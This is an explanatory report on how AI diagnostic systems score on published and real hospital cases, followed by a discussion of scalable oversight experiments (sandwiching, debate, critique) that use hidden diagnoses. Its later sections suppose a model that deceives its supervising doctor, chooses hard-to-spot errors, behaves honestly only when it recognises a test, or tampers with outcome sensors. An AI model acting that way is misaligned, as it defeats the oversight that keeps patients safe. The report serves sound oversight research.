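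The experiment tested o1 on the cases of patients who had already been through the hospital, so its answers could not affect their care. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) mentions one of them, a person with lupus whose case the model got right. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and, like Panthagani, note that naming the disease is often not an emergency doctor's main task.

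### Whether the best system on NEJM cases is the best elsewhere

Microsoft's newer study comes closest to directly testing whether rankings on NEJM cases carry over to emergency cases, because the same systems attempted both under the same SDBench rules. According to Inc. Russia and Punto Informatico, the simulated panel raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on the NEJM cases from 72% to almost 87%. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel.

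SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* reports that the main version of MAI-DxO ran on GPT-5. This version scored 80.3% on the emergency cases, where GPT-5 did almost equally well with and without the panel, according to Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026). GPT-5 alone must therefore have scored about 80%.

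These four results are enough for a rough rank correlation. Systems with about the same score share the average of their ranks:

| System | NEJM cases | Rank | Emergency cases | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with the panel | almost 87% | 1 | about 85% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 with the panel | 83.2% | 2 | 80.3% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | 3 | about 80% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 72% | 4 | about 85% | 1.5 |

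Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings have the same order, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. To calculate it, take how far each system is above or below the average rank of 2.5 on each set, multiply the two distances, and add up the results:

(1.5 × 1) + (0.5 × −1) + (−0.5 × −1) + (−1.5 × 1) = 0

The correlation is this sum divided by a measure of how spread out the ranks are, so it is also 0. If exact scores broke the two ties, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4.

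Four systems are too few to conclude that rankings on the two sets are unrelated in general. If the rankings were unrelated, four systems would still fall into the same order on both sets one time in 24 by chance. The four systems are also just two models, each in two settings. A correlation of about 0.65 among ten systems would be much better evidence that rankings carry over. Microsoft tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and could probably provide that evidence by running them all on both sets.

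The correlation also depends on which entries are ranked. If the doctors are added to the table as a fifth entry, they come last on both sets and the correlation rises to about 0.5, although the order of the AI systems hasn't changed. A benchmark can therefore appear to predict rankings well because it separates very strong entries from very weak ones, even if it can't rank the strong ones correctly.

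The individual results are more informative than the correlation. Without the panel, GPT-5 scored about 7 points higher than GPT-5.5 on NEJM cases and about 5 points lower on emergency cases. The difference between the models shifted by about 12 points, with a margin of error of about 9 if the scores are treated as independent. A hospital that used these NEJM scores to choose between the two models would have picked the one that did worse on emergency patients.

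The panel's effect changed even more. It raised GPT-5.5's score by 15 points on one set and not at all on the other, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. On NEJM cases, the panel also cut about $3,000 from GPT-5's bill of roughly $8,400 per case, but on emergency cases UA.News reports no significant improvement in cost or accuracy.

According to Infobae, a Microsoft spokesperson explained that gains naturally shrink as models approach a theoretical ceiling. This is plausible for GPT-5.5, because about 14% of the 325 recorded answers may be wrong due to errors in the hospital charts. If so, a system that diagnosed every patient correctly would score only about 86%, and a system could score well above that only by repeating the charts' errors. GPT-5.5 was already at 85%, so the panel had almost no room to improve its score.

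The ceiling explains the GPT-5 result less well, because GPT-5 scored about 80% and still had about 6 points left to gain. But the panel had added only 4 points to GPT-5's score on the NEJM cases, and a gain that small could easily disappear by chance in 325 cases.

The panel may also be better suited to NEJM cases. Dr. Challenger's objections to the favourite diagnosis should help when editors have chosen cases in which the obvious answer is wrong, but in an emergency department it is usually right. Alternatively, GPT-5.5's strangely low score on NEJM cases without the panel may reflect how it responded to a very short prompt, for instance by settling on a diagnosis before ordering enough tests. Microsoft could distinguish between these explanations by sorting the emergency cases by how misleading they were and checking whether the panel helped with the most misleading ones.

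Broader rankings have been more consistent between published cases and ordinary patients. Brodeur and colleagues found that the newer reasoning model outscored the older general one on both kinds of case, though the pairs were not identical (o1-preview and GPT-4 on NEJM cases, o1 and GPT-4o on emergency patients). AI systems also outscored the participating doctors on both kinds of case in both studies. NEJM scores therefore seem reasonable for telling a strong model from a weak one, but poor for choosing among the leading systems. Microsoft's results don't show how today's leading systems rank, because the study left out models such as GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5.

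### Whether the lead over doctors stays the same size

MAI-DxO outscored doctors with reference material by 47 points on NEJM cases. On the emergency cases, IBTimes UK reports that doctors with the same kind of help scored 46.8%, so the lead was about 34 points. KultureGeek puts the ratio of MAI-DxO's score to the doctors' at about 1.7, down from 2.3 on the NEJM cases.

MAI-DxO did slightly worse on the emergency cases, while the doctors did nearly 11 points better. The doctors probably improved because generalists see patients like these far more often than patients with rare diseases such as Erdheim-Chester disease.

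Errors in the answer keys exaggerate the fall in the lead. If 3.5% of NEJM's answers and 14% of the emergency answers are wrong, and no one's wrong diagnosis matches a wrong answer in the key, the true lead is about 49 points on the NEJM cases and 39 on the emergency cases. That is a fall of 10 points rather than 14, and a lead of 39 points is still very large.

The o1 study found a much smaller gap between the AI and doctors than Microsoft's study did. Both studies used patients admitted through Beth Israel's emergency department. Microsoft took its cases from the hospital's database, which Johnson and colleagues published. The AI scores were close, at 81.6% for o1 on admission and 80.3% for MAI-DxO. But the two doctors in the o1 study scored 78.9% and 69.7%, while those in Microsoft's study averaged 46.8%.

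The two studies had different patients and doctors, but their different test rules probably do more to explain the gap in results. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, doctors read notes that someone else had gathered and could list five diagnoses, and the AI and doctors were nearly level on admission. In Microsoft's study, doctors had to request each finding from the Gatekeeper and commit to a single answer, and the AI was more than 30 points ahead. The format of a test may therefore affect an AI's lead at least as much as the kind of patient does.

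This makes it risky to assume that the lead measured in any one test would hold for ordinary patients. Hospital doctors do have to decide what to ask and order, so Microsoft's format is more realistic in that respect. But they also examine the patient, talk to colleagues and revise their diagnosis for days, and neither test measured how well they do under those conditions.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

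Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues' study is the only one of the four in which the AI talked to real patients. It took place at a large primary care practice at Beth Israel between April and November 2025, and *The Lancet* published it in October 2026. Adults who had booked an urgent appointment about a single problem typed answers to AMIE's questions from home, up to five days before the visit. The clinic's triage staff had already ruled out emergencies.

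AMIE began by asking why the patient was coming in. It then chose each question based on the diseases it was considering and the information it still lacked. Before giving an assessment, it summarised the information it had gathered and invited corrections. Finally, it listed possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor. Another doctor watched every conversation by video link and could stop it.

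The patients' own doctors and nurse practitioners received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's chart, including later tests and specialists' notes, and chose the most reasonable final diagnosis. Two of them then scored AMIE's lists on the Bond scale, again counting 4s and 5s as correct.

AMIE ranked the final diagnosis first for 55 of the 98 patients (56%), in its top three for 73 (about 75%) and in its top seven for 88 (90%). These scores are much higher than on NEJM cases, where an earlier AMIE had the right diagnosis in its top ten only 59% of the time. The patients were presumably easier to diagnose, but the system was different too. Unlike the earlier AMIE, the clinic's version had no medical tuning and ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, with detailed instructions. After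 50 conversations it became too slow, and the team switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 90% combines results from two models.

The diagnoses from the chart review were also less certain than those from a biopsy. Tests such as scans, cultures or blood work had confirmed the diagnosis for 46 of the 98 patients. For the other 52, a doctor had presumed the final diagnosis without a confirming test. This is normal in primary care, where most people with a cough or a sore knee get better without anyone finding out exactly what was wrong. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for the patients with presumed diagnoses than for those with confirmed ones. Like Dr. CaBot, it may match doctors' opinions more often than proven diagnoses.

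The study's design may have strengthened this effect. The three internists hadn't seen AMIE's list, but the treating clinicians had been sent it, and at least 44 read AMIE's report before the appointment. If a clinician took a diagnosis from AMIE's list, wrote it in the chart and never tested it, the internists could have accepted it as the final diagnosis and then counted AMIE as correct. The team could estimate how often this happened by comparing AMIE's accuracy on untested diagnoses for patients whose clinicians had read the report and patients whose clinicians hadn't.

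Panels of three internists compared AMIE's lists of diagnoses and treatment plans with those in the clinicians' charts, without knowing which were AMIE's. The researchers had first cut the lists to the same length and put the plans in the same format. The panels found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective.

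One could see this as a good result for AMIE, which couldn't examine patients or see their full medical records. The clinicians could do both, and many also had AMIE's report, which may have improved their lists. This makes the comparison hard to interpret in either direction. With 98 patients, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

The result still contrasts with AMIE's record in simulations. According to Nature Asia, AMIE's plans in a separate study of disease management were more precise than physicians' and followed clinical guidelines more closely. With real patients in the clinic, its plans were worse than physicians' on cost and practicality. Guidelines describe good treatment for a typical patient. A doctor at the clinic also knows which tests it can do that afternoon and which follow-up this patient is likely to attend, and nobody can learn this from a published case.

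### How ordinary the patients were

The clinic's patients resembled the people most doctors see much more than NEJM's patients or the emergency admissions did. Many had complaints that would clear up without treatment, so the study included some of the people missing from the other tests. But its accuracy figures measure only how often the right diagnosis was on the list, so they don't account for false alarms.

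Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that a clinician considered one patient's conversation with AMIE mildly harmful because AMIE had mentioned lymphoma as a possibility, which might have made the patient anxious.

The participants were also a small, selected group. The clinic had 1,452 urgent appointments during the study, and only 98 patients, about 7%, completed both the conversation and the visit. The researchers excluded people whose main language wasn't English, pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint, and participants had to use a computer rather than a phone. More than half of the clinic's urgent patients were over 60, while about half of the participants were under 50. Older patients tend to have more illnesses and take more medicines, so they might be harder for AMIE to diagnose.

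The patients in the o1 emergency test, Microsoft's emergency cases and the AMIE study all came from Beth Israel, a leading teaching hospital whose staff may write fuller notes and order more tests than staff elsewhere. The three studies are therefore not independent checks. If something about the hospital makes its patients easier for AI to diagnose, all three results will be too high for other settings, and a rural clinic or a hospital in another country would have to run its own test to find out.

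### MIRA and simulated hospital work

A referee of *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* described an earlier version of MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) as working in an "EHR-like environment", a copy of a hospital's electronic record system, and carrying out tasks from talking to the patient to diagnosis and treatment planning. This is a broader test than naming a disease from a finished write-up, because MIRA has to find the relevant information and act on it, and an error at one step can affect the next.

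The head of the university's hospital praises MIRA's "high diagnostic accuracy in real patient cases" in the university's announcement (TU Dresden, 2026). The cases come from the records of real hospital patients, but a simulation built on each record answers MIRA's questions, and a simulated patient can't get better or worse after MIRA chooses a treatment.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) reports that the researchers stress this limit and want prospective studies, which follow patients forward from the start of the study, to test whether the system is safe and improves outcomes. MIRA's results make it more believable that AI can handle whole hospital cases in addition to published ones. To show whether NEJM scores predict that ability, someone would also need to run MIRA and several competing systems on the published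 cases.

### Whether patients do better

None of the four studies measured whether AI made patients healthier. In three of them, the AI couldn't have affected patients' health because they had been treated before it was given their records. In the AMIE study, every patient had a conversation with the AI, so there was no comparison group.

The AMIE study has some evidence on steps that might lead to better care. Of the 44 survey responses from clinicians who had read AMIE's report, 33 indicated that it helped them prepare, and 25 that it may have changed what they did. These are the clinicians' own impressions, and any changes could have been for the worse. Clinicians returned surveys for only 60 of the 98 appointments.

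The safety results were encouraging but limited. The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, though TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that they noted one hallucination (a false statement by the model) and provided clarification in five cases. An event that doesn't happen in 100 attempts could still have a true rate as high as about 3%. At that rate, doctors would need to stop more than 40 conversations across the clinic's 1,452 urgent appointments.

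Earlier trials with GPT-4, which Brodeur and colleagues used for comparison, give good reason not to assume that a high score leads to better care. On the six unpublished diagnostic cases, doctors with ordinary resources had a median score of 74% and doctors with access to GPT-4 had 76%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. On the treatment cases, access to GPT-4 raised the doctors' median from 34% to 41%, about level with GPT-4's own 42%. How much a model improves care depends on what doctors ask it and whether they believe its answers, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure.

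To find out whether patients benefit, researchers would have to assign some of them at random to care with the AI and compare what happens to the two groups. Suppose that 5% of patients come to harm from a diagnostic error under ordinary care and that AI could reduce this to 4%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group would need about

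7.84 × [(0.05 × 0.95) + (0.04 × 0.96)] ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700 patients

The Boston clinic would need more than five years to supply enough patients for both groups, even if every patient with an urgent appointment took part. A trial could be smaller if it measured something more common, such as the time until patients get the right diagnosis, but researchers would then have to show that earlier diagnosis led to better health.

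Inc. Russia reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will receive their usual care and those who consent will also get MAI-DxO's recommendations. The researchers will compare these recommendations with the doctors' decisions. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, agrees that the system needs clinical validation, and Dominic King told reporters that the study could begin within months, according to SMARTmania. The study should show how MAI-DxO performs when real patients answer its questions and real laboratories report the results. But if the researchers mainly measure how often the system agrees with the doctors, they will have trouble showing that either was right. They will also need a randomly chosen comparison group to show that the recommendations helped patients.

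## Using hidden diagnoses to test how people supervise a better diagnostician

When an AI diagnoses better than the doctor responsible for it, the doctor will often disagree with it and be wrong. Suppose a generalist reads the presentation of Case 18-2025 and suspects lupus, while the AI names Erdheim-Chester disease, which the generalist has never seen. The AI is usually right, so it is probably right here, but the generalist still has to catch its mistakes while knowing less medicine than it does. The generalist can't do that by accepting every diagnosis, and would lose the benefit of the AI's greater accuracy by overruling every unfamiliar one.

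Some developers already plan to give doctors this job. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that interviews patients but is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or a treatment plan. It drafts both for a primary care doctor, who can edit the draft before the patient sees it. This review protects patients only if the doctor can tell a bad draft from a good one.

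AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists difficult medical diagnoses among the tasks where people can no longer simply check an AI's output. Case records are useful for studying this problem because each has an answer that researchers can hide from the doctor until the end.

### Sandwiching

The standard experiment comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which starts with a medical example. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had been trained on a lot of text about symptoms and remedies, and could probably have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But it had learned to continue text as a random internet user might, so asking it a question didn't reliably produce its best advice. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge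 than the model could get that advice, and how they would know they had succeeded.

Cotra proposed "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to get the model to perform as well as it would under the experts' guidance. For example, people who can't program might train a model to write code, and researchers would compare the result with a model trained by software engineers.

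Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, divided the experiment into two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well, without help from the experts or their writings. The experts then judge the result. In the outer loop, the researchers change the method of supervision and try again. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to correct the supervisors of a model that outperforms every expert.

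Bowman and colleagues also ran a simplified version that used multiple-choice questions, with an answer key in place of the experts. On exam questions from many subjects, participants scored 57% alone and 75% with a chatbot's help, while the chatbot's best score alone was 66%. On questions about a long story that they had five minutes to read, participants scored 49% alone and 77% with help, while the chatbot alone scored 67%.

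These results are encouraging, but the participants had an easier job than a real supervisor. They saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the chatbot. Even with this feedback, they sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident. Bowman and colleagues also left out one participant from each of the two groups of five, because both had outscored the chatbot without help and the experiment needed people who knew less than it did.

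A doctor could use some of their tactics. They asked for individual facts before asking for an overall answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't bias their thinking. They also asked about each option in a new conversation and looked for inconsistencies. A doctor could ask in one conversation whether IgG4-related disease explains a patient's thirst, and in another whether Erdheim-Chester disease does.

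### Why a confirmed diagnosis can replace the expert

Experts can check the supervisors' decisions only if the experts know more than the model. Once the model knows more than they do, the limits of their knowledge limit how accurate their marks can be, just as they would limit any other answer key based on expert opinion.

Cotra anticipated this difficulty and suggested using hindsight. If a model picks stocks better than any analyst, researchers can wait a year and see which stocks went up. Recognising a good outcome afterwards is usually easier than making the right decision beforehand. A confirmed diagnosis provides this kind of hindsight. After an endoscopy has found a swallowed toothpick, a first-year medical student can tell whether a proposed diagnosis was right.

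NEJM cases can be used to test how people supervise models that are weaker or stronger than the best doctors. The o3 model did better than generalists but worse than the discussants, so researchers could use it for a sandwiching experiment in Cotra's original sense, with generalists supervising the model and the discussant's published reasoning as the expert check. For a model that outperforms the discussants, researchers could still use the confirmed diagnosis as the check, although in the small share of cases where that diagnosis is wrong, they would penalise a supervisor who rightly trusted the model.

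Cotra wanted researchers to practise supervising without relying on outcomes, and to use outcomes only to check whether a method had worked, because a very capable system might tamper with the cameras and sensors that measure them. Cotra also preferred "fuzzy" tasks, for which no simple training signal exists. Diagnosis with a known answer isn't very fuzzy, since a developer could train a model directly on thousands of confirmed cases without involving a doctor. Hiding the answer makes the task artificially hard, so that researchers can practise for decisions that no biopsy can settle, such as whether to operate on a frail patient.

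### A protocol for case records

An experiment with junior doctors could go as follows:

1. **Choose the cases.** Researchers pick records that end in a decisive test, and remove that test and everything after it. They exclude any case that a participating doctor has read.
2. **Record the doctor's own opinion.** A doctor in the second year of training, for example, writes down a diagnosis and the probability that it is right.
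3. **Get the model's answer.** The model diagnoses the case without seeing the doctor's opinion. The researchers check that it is more accurate than the doctors on the whole set.
4. **Provide help.** The researchers randomly assign each doctor to see the model's answer alone, the answer with a defence of it, the answer with a critique from another model, or a debate between two models.
5. **Ask for a decision.** The doctor gives a final diagnosis and a new probability. Nobody tells the doctor which earlier decisions were right.
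6. **Reveal the confirmed diagnosis.** A marker who doesn't know what help the doctor had compares the decision with the published answer.
7. **Improve the method.** The researchers revise the form of help and test it on new cases with new doctors.

In consultancy, a single model defends its answer, while in debate, two models argue for different answers and the doctor acts as judge. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time. When the consultants were people, they caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

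This could happen in Case 18-2025. A consultant defending IgG4-related disease could dwell on the thickened tissue around the woman's kidneys and never mention her thirst, but an opponent arguing for Erdheim-Chester disease would bring it up. Debate relies on the assumption that a convincing lie is harder to tell than to refute. That may not be true if the refutation depends on medicine the doctor doesn't know.

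A critique may work nearly as well as a full debate, with fewer rounds of argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested weaker AI models as judges of stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judging in three of the five pairs of models tested, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

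In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judges tended to treat its objections as evidence without checking them. If the same holds in medicine, a critic that knows no more than the junior doctor won't help much, and the doctor will have to check each objection against the case. There were only five pairs and no medical questions, so this is a hypothesis to test on case records. Researchers could first try it with a small language model in place of the junior doctor, which would let them compare dozens of methods before recruiting anyone.

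### The AMIE study

McDuff and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they were studying whether AMIE helps doctors rather than how doctors supervise it. They recruited 20 US internists, with a median of nine years' experience, and paired those with similar experience. Each pair received about 30 of the 302 NEJM cases. For each case, the researchers randomly assigned one doctor to get help from AMIE and the other to use search engines and other references.

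Both doctors read the presentation, including the initial images and laboratory tables, but not the discussion or any later scans or biopsies. AMIE received only the text of the patient's history. Each doctor listed three to ten diagnoses without help, then revised the list with the assigned help.

Doctors with AMIE started with a suggested question asking for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them. They could then ask anything, and averaged about three questions per case. The researchers warned them not to ask about findings that the case didn't mention, because AMIE might make them up. These doctors could also use search engines but rarely did. Revising the list took a little over seven minutes with either kind of help. A specialist who had read the full record then rated the lists without knowing who or what had produced them.

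| Who made the list | Top-10 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 36.1% |
| Doctors with search | 44.4% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 51.7% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% |

One way to measure how well the doctors used AMIE is to calculate how much of the gap between them and the model they closed:

share of gap recovered = (accuracy with help − accuracy without help) ÷ (model's accuracy − accuracy without help)

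= (51.7 − 36.1) ÷ (59.1 − 36.1) ≈ 68%

Search recovered 36% on the same measure. Some of that may come from a second look at the case, which doctors with AMIE also had.

The 36.1% appears to be the starting score of the doctors who later used search. With AMIE's help, doctors added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, a net gain of 62. They finished with 156 correct lists, so they must have started with 94, or about 31%. From that starting score, they recovered 74% of the gap. McDuff and colleagues also report 33.6% for all unaided lists together, which gives 71%. The share is around 70% in all three calculations.

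AMIE was barely more helpful than search on top-1 accuracy, with doctors recovering 70% of the gap with AMIE and 63% with search. The results also varied by specialty. In 42 neurology cases, doctors with AMIE recovered 80% of the gap in top-10 accuracy. In 33 paediatric cases they recovered only 33%, slightly less than with search. Internists seldom treat children, so they may have had trouble recognising AMIE's good suggestions, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

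### Why the doctors didn't match AMIE

Any doctor could have matched AMIE by copying its ten suggestions, but the doctors filtered them and evidently rejected some correct ones. McDuff and colleagues interviewed five of the doctors and suggested three explanations.

The doctors tended to stick to their first ideas, perhaps more than usual because the study had made them write those ideas down. Their follow-up questions could also lead AMIE towards conclusions that the evidence didn't support. AMIE didn't make clear which of its answers were uncertain, so the doctors had trouble knowing how far to trust it. One doctor found it most helpful in simpler cases with a telltale sign, and said that in complex cases it still drew conclusions from isolated symptoms.

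AMIE doesn't seem to have led many doctors to abandon correct answers. Doctors using AMIE dropped the right diagnosis in 11 of the 94 cases where they had started with it (12%), compared with 12 of 109 (11%) for doctors using search. More correct diagnoses were missed because doctors didn't take AMIE's good suggestions or because AMIE never made them. Of the 208 cases where the right diagnosis was missing from the first list, doctors with AMIE added it in 35%.

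If doctors stick to their first ideas, it might help to show them the AI's answer first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 doctors and six unpublished cases based on real patients. A customised GPT-4 gave its own assessment and could compare it with the doctor's, pointing out where the two disagreed and criticising both. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary references, 82% when they consulted the AI after answering, and 85% when they saw its answer first. The overall difference between seeing the AI's answer first and seeing it second was not statistically significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw it first scored about 9 points higher.

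Everett and colleagues also noticed a flaw that could spoil a supervision experiment. They had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced its analysis anyway. A doctor whose own opinion is repeated back to them may become more confident without any new evidence. The model in the protocol therefore answers before it receives the doctor's opinion.

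### Copying an answer and judging it

A doctor who copies every answer from the AI recovers 100% of the gap without judging anything, so a high share of the gap recovered doesn't prove that people supervised the AI well. Researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI was wrong to find out whether doctors can judge its answers.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. The doctors answered multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from medical guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

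Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of these decisions. Doctors therefore recovered 71% of the gap, much like the doctors with AMIE, and would have done better by always copying CORA. They would have done even better, scoring 94%, if they had always sided with whichever of the two was right.

| Study | Without the AI | With the AI | AI alone | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
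| McDuff and colleagues, top-10 accuracy | 36.1% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 68% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | 71% |

(Everett and colleagues' abstract gives 90% for the AI alone instead of 87%, which would lower their two shares to 67% and 47%.)

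The citations helped doctors accept good advice but made them worse at rejecting bad advice. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to CORA's answer 77% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only 35% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer, and 92% of the time if none did. The 35% figure comes from just 23 decisions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 53%. Still, it is a reason for caution with any method that gives doctors evidence, because a passage can be about the right disease without proving the answer.

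Explanations have had mixed effects too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from NEJM's Image Challenge and were scored against the journal's diagnoses. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 12 points higher than those without AI, while those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses scored only 2.5 points higher.

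When GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw the step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning may have exposed GPT-4's mistakes, but GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 65% for the first diagnosis on the list). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

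*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports less encouraging results about explanations. Doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases from real admission records, and when the AI's response was misleading, their answers often failed to improve or got worse. Showing them the AI's reasoning didn't help. The estimates are very imprecise, but these patients are more like the ones in NEJM's cases than patients with common skin complaints are.

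A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the AI hasn't necessarily followed it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read slides with and without AI. When the AI was wrong, the pathologists' final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of 120 readings. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12, the pathologist had changed a right answer to the AI's wrong one. The protocol therefore records the doctor's own opinion before offering any help.

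A person working with a model can sometimes do better than either alone. In a randomised trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than either students without it or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues' participants had shown the same pattern on their questions. This can only happen if the person and the model make different mistakes and the person can tell which of them is wrong.

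### Too few wrong answers

The most informative cases are the ones the model gets wrong, and they become rarer as models improve. NEJM publishes about forty records a year. A model that is right 83% of the time would get about seven of them wrong, and one that is right 95% of the time would get two wrong. Recruiting more doctors would give more decisions about those two cases, but it wouldn't show whether the doctors can catch other kinds of mistakes.

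Older records would supply more cases, as long as the doctors hadn't read them, but they may be in the model's training data. For the AMIE study, McDuff and colleagues searched the model's training text and found passages from 51 of the 302 records. Memorisation matters less here than in a test of diagnostic skill, because the doctor still has to decide whether to believe the answer. But a model that has memorised the right diagnosis won't make the mistakes that the test needs.

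Researchers can get around the shortage by telling the model to defend a plausible wrong diagnosis in some cases. The doctor would know that this might happen but not in which cases. To keep the test fair, the model would have to defend right and wrong answers in the same format and at similar length.

### Models that try to mislead

Deliberately wrong answers would also help with another limitation, which is that the AI made ordinary mistakes in most of these experiments. A system trying to deceive the doctor supervising it could choose the errors that doctor was least likely to notice, and a method that catches ordinary mistakes might miss them.

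Deliberately bad advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

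Explanations may not stop biased AI advice from misleading clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Even in these experiments, supervision is easier than it would be with a deceptive model, because the researchers chose the wrong answers and the AI didn't adapt its arguments to the doctor. A language model instructed to mislead would be a harder test, but it would still be following the researchers' instructions. A model with its own reason to deceive might answer honestly whenever a case looked like a test, and NEJM's case records are very easy to recognise by their style.

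### Decisions that the diagnosis can't check

The hidden diagnosis shows whether the doctor was right to accept the model's diagnosis, but not whether the model's explanation was sound or its treatment plan safe. Under the protocol, a junior doctor who approved everything in Dr. CaBot's talk at the Harvard contest, including the needless biopsy, would count as a successful supervisor.

Researchers could test how well a doctor checks some of the explanation by planting false statements in it, such as a scan result that isn't in the record, and counting how many the doctor finds. Treatment is harder to test, because nobody knows how the patient would have done under a different plan. In Everett and colleagues' trial, only the final diagnosis had a predefined correct answer, and physicians marked the rest, including the next steps, using their own judgement.

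A method that works for diagnosis may therefore fail for treatment, where supervisors will need it most. Researchers could test this by developing the method on diagnoses, then trying it unchanged on a medical question with a different hidden outcome, such as which patients will return to hospital within a month. If doctors could still tell the model's good predictions from its bad ones, they would have more reason to trust the method where no outcome can show whether the model is right.
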